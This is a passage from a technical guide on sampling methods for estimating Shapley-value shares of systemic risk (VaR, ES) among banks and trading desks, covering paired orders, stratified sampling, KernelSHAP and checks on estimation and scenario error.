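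In general, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between a member's contributions in an order and in its reverse. This correlation is −0.91 for A and −0.5 for C. It can also be positive, as in the example from Garratt and colleagues, where a crisis occurs if at least two of three banks fail. A bank adds 1 if it comes second and 0 otherwise. A bank that comes second in one order also comes second in the reverse, so the reverse order provides no new information. With 100 orders, pairing raises the standard error from 0.047 to 0.067.

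The standard error has to be computed with each pair's average counted as one draw. Treating the 100 orders as independent would give a standard error of 0.227 for A, which would not show the improvement.

### Sampling each coalition size separately

When orders are sampled at random, how often each member joins first, second or last varies by chance. Stratified sampling removes this source of error by sampling each coalition size separately and averaging the results across sizes. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) describes a version in which each combination of member and position is a separate stratum.

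The sampling works best when each stratum gets draws in proportion to its standard deviation. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) proves that the variance under this allocation is never higher than with random orders. In the chain, A always adds 4 to the empty coalition and 9 to the pair BC, but it adds either 4 or 7 to a single bank. If 98 of 100 draws go to single-bank coalitions and the other two go to the sizes where A's contribution is constant, A's standard error is 0.051.

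The analyst doesn't know these standard deviations in advance. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) describes an algorithm that divides half its draws evenly across the strata, estimates the standard deviations, and uses them to allocate the rest. This takes a lot of computation in large networks. A network with 182 members has 33,124 strata, so even ten draws from each would require computing 331,240 marginal contributions.

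Sampling a coalition for one member also gives fewer marginal contributions for the same computation. Each sample takes two risk calculations and gives one contribution, while a random order gives n contributions from n calculations. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) avoids this disadvantage by using every calculated risk in the estimates for all members. For each member and coalition size, it averages the risks of sampled coalitions that include the member and subtracts the average for those that don't.

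### The 9/11 hijackers' network

van Campen, Hamers and colleagues (2016), in *A New Approximation Method for the Shapley Value*, used a form of stratified sampling to rank the people in the network behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. An earlier study had ranked only the 19 hijackers. The extended network, which also includes their accomplices, has 69 members and about 5.9 × 10^20 coalitions. A coalition's value depends on both its members' characteristics and the links between them.

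Their method, structured random sampling, makes each member occupy every position equally often:

1. Draw a number of random orders that is a multiple of n, and divide them into n groups of equal size.
2. Take one member. In the first group, swap it with whoever is first, in the second group with whoever is second, and so on.
3. Average the member's contributions in the altered orders.
4. Go back to the original orders and repeat for the next member.

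With the same number of orders, this reduced the average error by almost 30% compared with plain random sampling. But each member has its own altered orders, so most of its contributions take two risk calculations instead of one. With plain sampling, the extra computation could go toward drawing twice as many orders, which would reduce the error by 29%. The advantage therefore largely disappears if the risk calculations take up most of the computing time.

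The estimates also no longer sum to the total being divided. In a three-player example from the paper, they sum to 11.67 instead of 10. This matters little for ranking suspects, but an analyst who used the method to divide a cost would have to correct the shares.

### Finding the shares by regression

The Shapley value is also the solution to a regression problem. Suppose we try to approximate every coalition's risk by the sum of fixed amounts $x_i$ for its members. The Shapley shares are the amounts that minimise

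$$\sum_{S}\frac{n-1}{\binom ns\,s\,(n-s)}\Big(v(S)-\sum_{i\in S}x_i\Big)^2$$

subject to the condition that all the amounts sum to v(N). Here s is the size of S, and the sum covers every coalition except the empty and full ones.

For three members, all the weights are 1/3. In the chain, the condition that the amounts sum to 9 turns the problem into minimising

$$(x_A-4)^2+(x_A-9)^2+x_B^2+(x_B-5)^2+x_C^2+(x_C-2)^2.$$

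Without the condition, the best amounts would be 6.5, 2.5 and 1, which are the same averages of standalone risk and leave-one-out contribution as before. The condition lowers each amount by 1/3, which gives the exact shares.

KernelSHAP, a method for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models, solves the same problem with a random sample of coalitions. It draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to the weights and fits the amounts to the risk figures of the sampled coalitions. The shares still sum to v(N), and each risk calculation helps estimate every member's share. But the estimates are not strictly unbiased, and Mayer and Wüthrich point out that a sample may contain too few different coalitions to determine the shares.

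The weights favour very small and very large coalitions. With 20 members, about 30% of the draws go to the 40 coalitions that have 1 or 19 members, so the same coalitions come up repeatedly. *RelShap* (Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) describes Leverage SHAP as choosing a coalition size almost uniformly and then picking a coalition of that size at random. This spreads the draws more evenly, and those 40 coalitions get about 11% of them.

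### What the machine-learning tests found

KernelSHAP can also use pairs, by matching each sampled coalition with the coalition of all the other members. Mayer and Wüthrich compared this version with paired orders. For the same number of pairs, the two had similar errors in a test with four members, but paired orders were clearly more accurate with ten. However, by their count, a pair of orders among ten members takes 20 risk calculations, while a pair of coalitions takes two. After adjusting for this, they found KernelSHAP more efficient.

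Sampling orders has another advantage if the network splits into groups that don't interact. Every order then gives each group its exact total, and only the division within the groups is uncertain. In one five-member test, two members interacted only with each other. A single pair of orders gave the first member's exact share, −0.815, while KernelSHAP with 100 samples gave −0.859.

Sampling may also improve if no coalition is drawn twice. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (Aanes, 2026) calculates how many coalitions of each size to include, then draws that many different ones. The paper tests this method by explaining predictions of life expectancy from five and 16 features, such as schooling and infant deaths. Over 300 repetitions, it was about as accurate as an existing program that samples with replacement. The larger test used only 400 of the 65,534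 possible partial coalitions, so there was little to gain from excluding repeats. A risk analyst can get part of the benefit by storing each coalition's figure and reusing it if that coalition is drawn again.

Aanes also tested ways to estimate standard errors by resampling the coalitions already drawn. In a test with 16 features, the existing program's standard errors were too small for most features, while a new resampling method came close to the true errors. With five features, some of the new method's estimates were slightly too small. Standard errors from these regression methods therefore also need checking.

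The proofs behind these methods apply to any risk function, but the accuracy comparisons come from machine-learning tasks and may not carry over to tail risk. Mayer and Wüthrich tested accuracy on a smooth function, the exponential of a weighted sum, and Aanes explained a linear model's predictions. In a banking network, one more member can push several others into default, so the risk may jump. The tests also treated each coalition's value as known, whereas a VaR or ES figure is itself an estimate.

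### Trading desks

Scaringi and Bianchetti tested paired orders on risk measures that banks use. The algorithm they printed needs a correction. It goes through an order and its reverse together, averages the two changes in risk at each step, and credits the average to the member that joined in the original order, even though a different member usually joined in the reverse. On the chain, this would converge to 4.58, 2.58 and 1.83 instead of 6.17, 2.17 and 0.67.

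These wrong shares are halfway between the Shapley shares and an equal split of 3 each, and the same happens with any odd number of members. A correct program must keep the two orders separate and credit each change to the member that caused it. The printed formula for the standard error also lacks the division by the square root of the number of draws, so with 5,000 draws it would overstate the error by a factor of about 70. The paper does not show whether the program behind the results had either fault.

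The first test of the algorithm used 20 independent units with identical normal distributions. The total VaR was 10.404, so each unit's exact share was 0.520. After 5,000 pairs of orders, the estimates were close to this value. But the test could not have revealed the misplaced credits, because an equal split is correct for identical units.

Scaringi and Bianchetti ran a more realistic test on a bank's trading book with hundreds of thousands of instruments. They measured risk as the sum of VaR under recent market conditions and VaR in a period of stress, each calculated from 250 days of data. They computed exact shares for the four divisions at the top level and the 12 units below them, and estimated the shares of the 24 desks at the lowest level from 5,000 pairs of orders. Three standard deviations of sampling error were too small to see on their chart. This is encouraging for portfolios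 without contagion, although the paper gives no exact shares for the 24 desks to check the estimates against.

They conclude that sampling becomes faster than exact calculation at about 10 to 14 units, depending on how many orders the sampling program draws. But their exact program recalculates the same coalitions many times, and their count of risk calculations for sampling seems to leave out the reverse orders. If both programs calculate the full network's risk only once and the exact program also reuses all its other figures, sampling 5,000 pairs of orders takes more risk calculations than the exact method for up to 17 members and fewer from 18 on. The gap then widens quickly. With 24 desks, sampling takes about 230,000 risk calculations, compared with 16.8 million for the exact method.

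Storing the figures helps the sampling program as well. With 20 members, 10,000 orders contain 190,000 partial coalitions, but only about 111,000 different ones.

### Extreme events in simulated societies

Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, used sampling to explain events such as market crashes in simulations whose agents are language models. Their coalitions consisted of individual actions rather than agents. They measured the risk of a set of actions by rerunning the simulation with those actions kept and all others replaced by actions that experts consider safe. They then added up the actions' shares of the risk by agent, time step or type of behaviour.

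The accuracy test used four agents over five time steps, which gives 20 actions, few enough to compute exact shares. Cosine similarity measures how well the estimated shares agree with the exact ones, and it is 1 when the two are exactly proportional. The table gives the lowest and highest average similarity among five language models.

| Sample size | Simulated economy | Simulated financial market |
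|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.931–0.976 | 0.663–0.969 |
| 100 | 0.972–0.986 | 0.950–0.996 |
| 1,000 | 0.991–0.997 | 0.995–0.999 |

They chose 1,000 samples for the rest of the study. This is enough to identify the main causes of an event, which they found were typically a few agents. But cosine similarity is not sensitive to errors in small shares. If the exact shares are 10 and 1 and the estimates are 10 and −0.4, the similarity is still 0.99, although the second estimate has the wrong sign. A study that divides costs would need to report the error in each share.

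### Too few orders or too few scenarios

Tang and colleagues explain a single event, so each set of actions has one outcome. VaR and ES instead summarise many possible outcomes, so estimating them from simulated scenarios adds a second source of error. As the number of sampled orders grows, the estimated shares approach the exact Shapley value of the simulated risk figures, but they will still be wrong if those figures come from too few scenarios.

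In the trading-book test, the error from sampling orders was too small to see, but a 1% VaR based on 250 days of data depends on the two or three worst days. For independent, normally distributed losses, the standard error of such a VaR is about 10% of its value, and sampling more orders would not reduce it. In another test, Scaringi and Bianchetti computed exact shares for ten identical units with different numbers of scenarios. The shares of standard deviation were already close to their true values with 10,000 scenarios, while those of VaR and ES needed more.

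Suppose a share has a standard error of 0.1 from the choice of orders and 0.4 from the choice of scenarios. If the two errors are independent, the combined standard error is 0.41. Using four times as many orders lowers it only to 0.40, while using four times as many scenarios lowers it to 0.22. If the work is proportional to the number of orders times the number of scenarios, the combined error for a fixed amount of work is smallest when the two errors are equal.

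All coalitions should be evaluated on the same scenarios, because a marginal contribution is the difference between two risk figures. Suppose adding a bank to a coalition raises the ES from 100 to 101, and each figure has a standard error of 2. With separate scenarios, the difference of 1 has a standard error of 2.83, which is too large to detect the bank's effect. If shared scenarios give the two errors a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.28. Shared scenarios also ensure that a bank that adds no loss in any scenario gets a share of exactly zero.

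A single table of stored losses ensures this when there is no contagion, as in Scaringi and Bianchetti's tests. If there is contagion, the program has to recalculate the losses for each coalition, but it can reuse the same shocks. In Drehmann and Tarashev's model, the program would draw the common shock and every bank's own shock once, then run the clearing procedure on those shocks for each coalition.

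An analyst could also use one set of scenarios throughout each order and draw a new set for the next. This averages out more of the noise, but the total to be divided changes from order to order, and the program can't reuse figures stored from earlier orders. Small samples also still tend to understate ES. With 100 scenarios, the estimated ES for the worst 1% is the largest loss. For normally distributed losses with a mean of zero, this averages 2.51 standard deviations, while the true ES is 2.67.

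### Checking the estimates

Several checks can catch programming mistakes and show how far to trust the shares:

1. Run the program on a small network of unlike members with known shares. The chain of three banks would expose the faults in both printed algorithms, while identical members can hide them.

2. Report a confidence interval for every share. With 182 separate intervals at 95%, about nine would miss the exact value. Using 3.64 standard errors instead of 1.96 gives about 95% confidence that all of them are right, if the errors are close to normal.

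3. Test the ranks directly. To compare A with B, subtract B's contribution from A's in each order and calculate the standard error of the average difference. In the chain, it is 0.44 with 100 independent orders. Treating the two estimates as unrelated would give 0.32, which is too small because an order that overstates A's share tends to understate B's. Splitting the orders into ten batches also shows which members change places from one batch to the next.

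4. Repeat the whole calculation with several independent sets of scenarios. If the shares differ more between sets than the standard errors from sampling orders suggest, the analyst needs more scenarios rather than more orders.

5. Compute exact shares for a small part of the network. For 12 banks, with safe claims in place of their links to the others, this takes 4,095 risk calculations. Sampling the same 12 banks shows whether the confidence intervals contain the exact shares as often as they should. The 12 should include banks that are closely linked, since a group of unconnected banks would make the test too easy.
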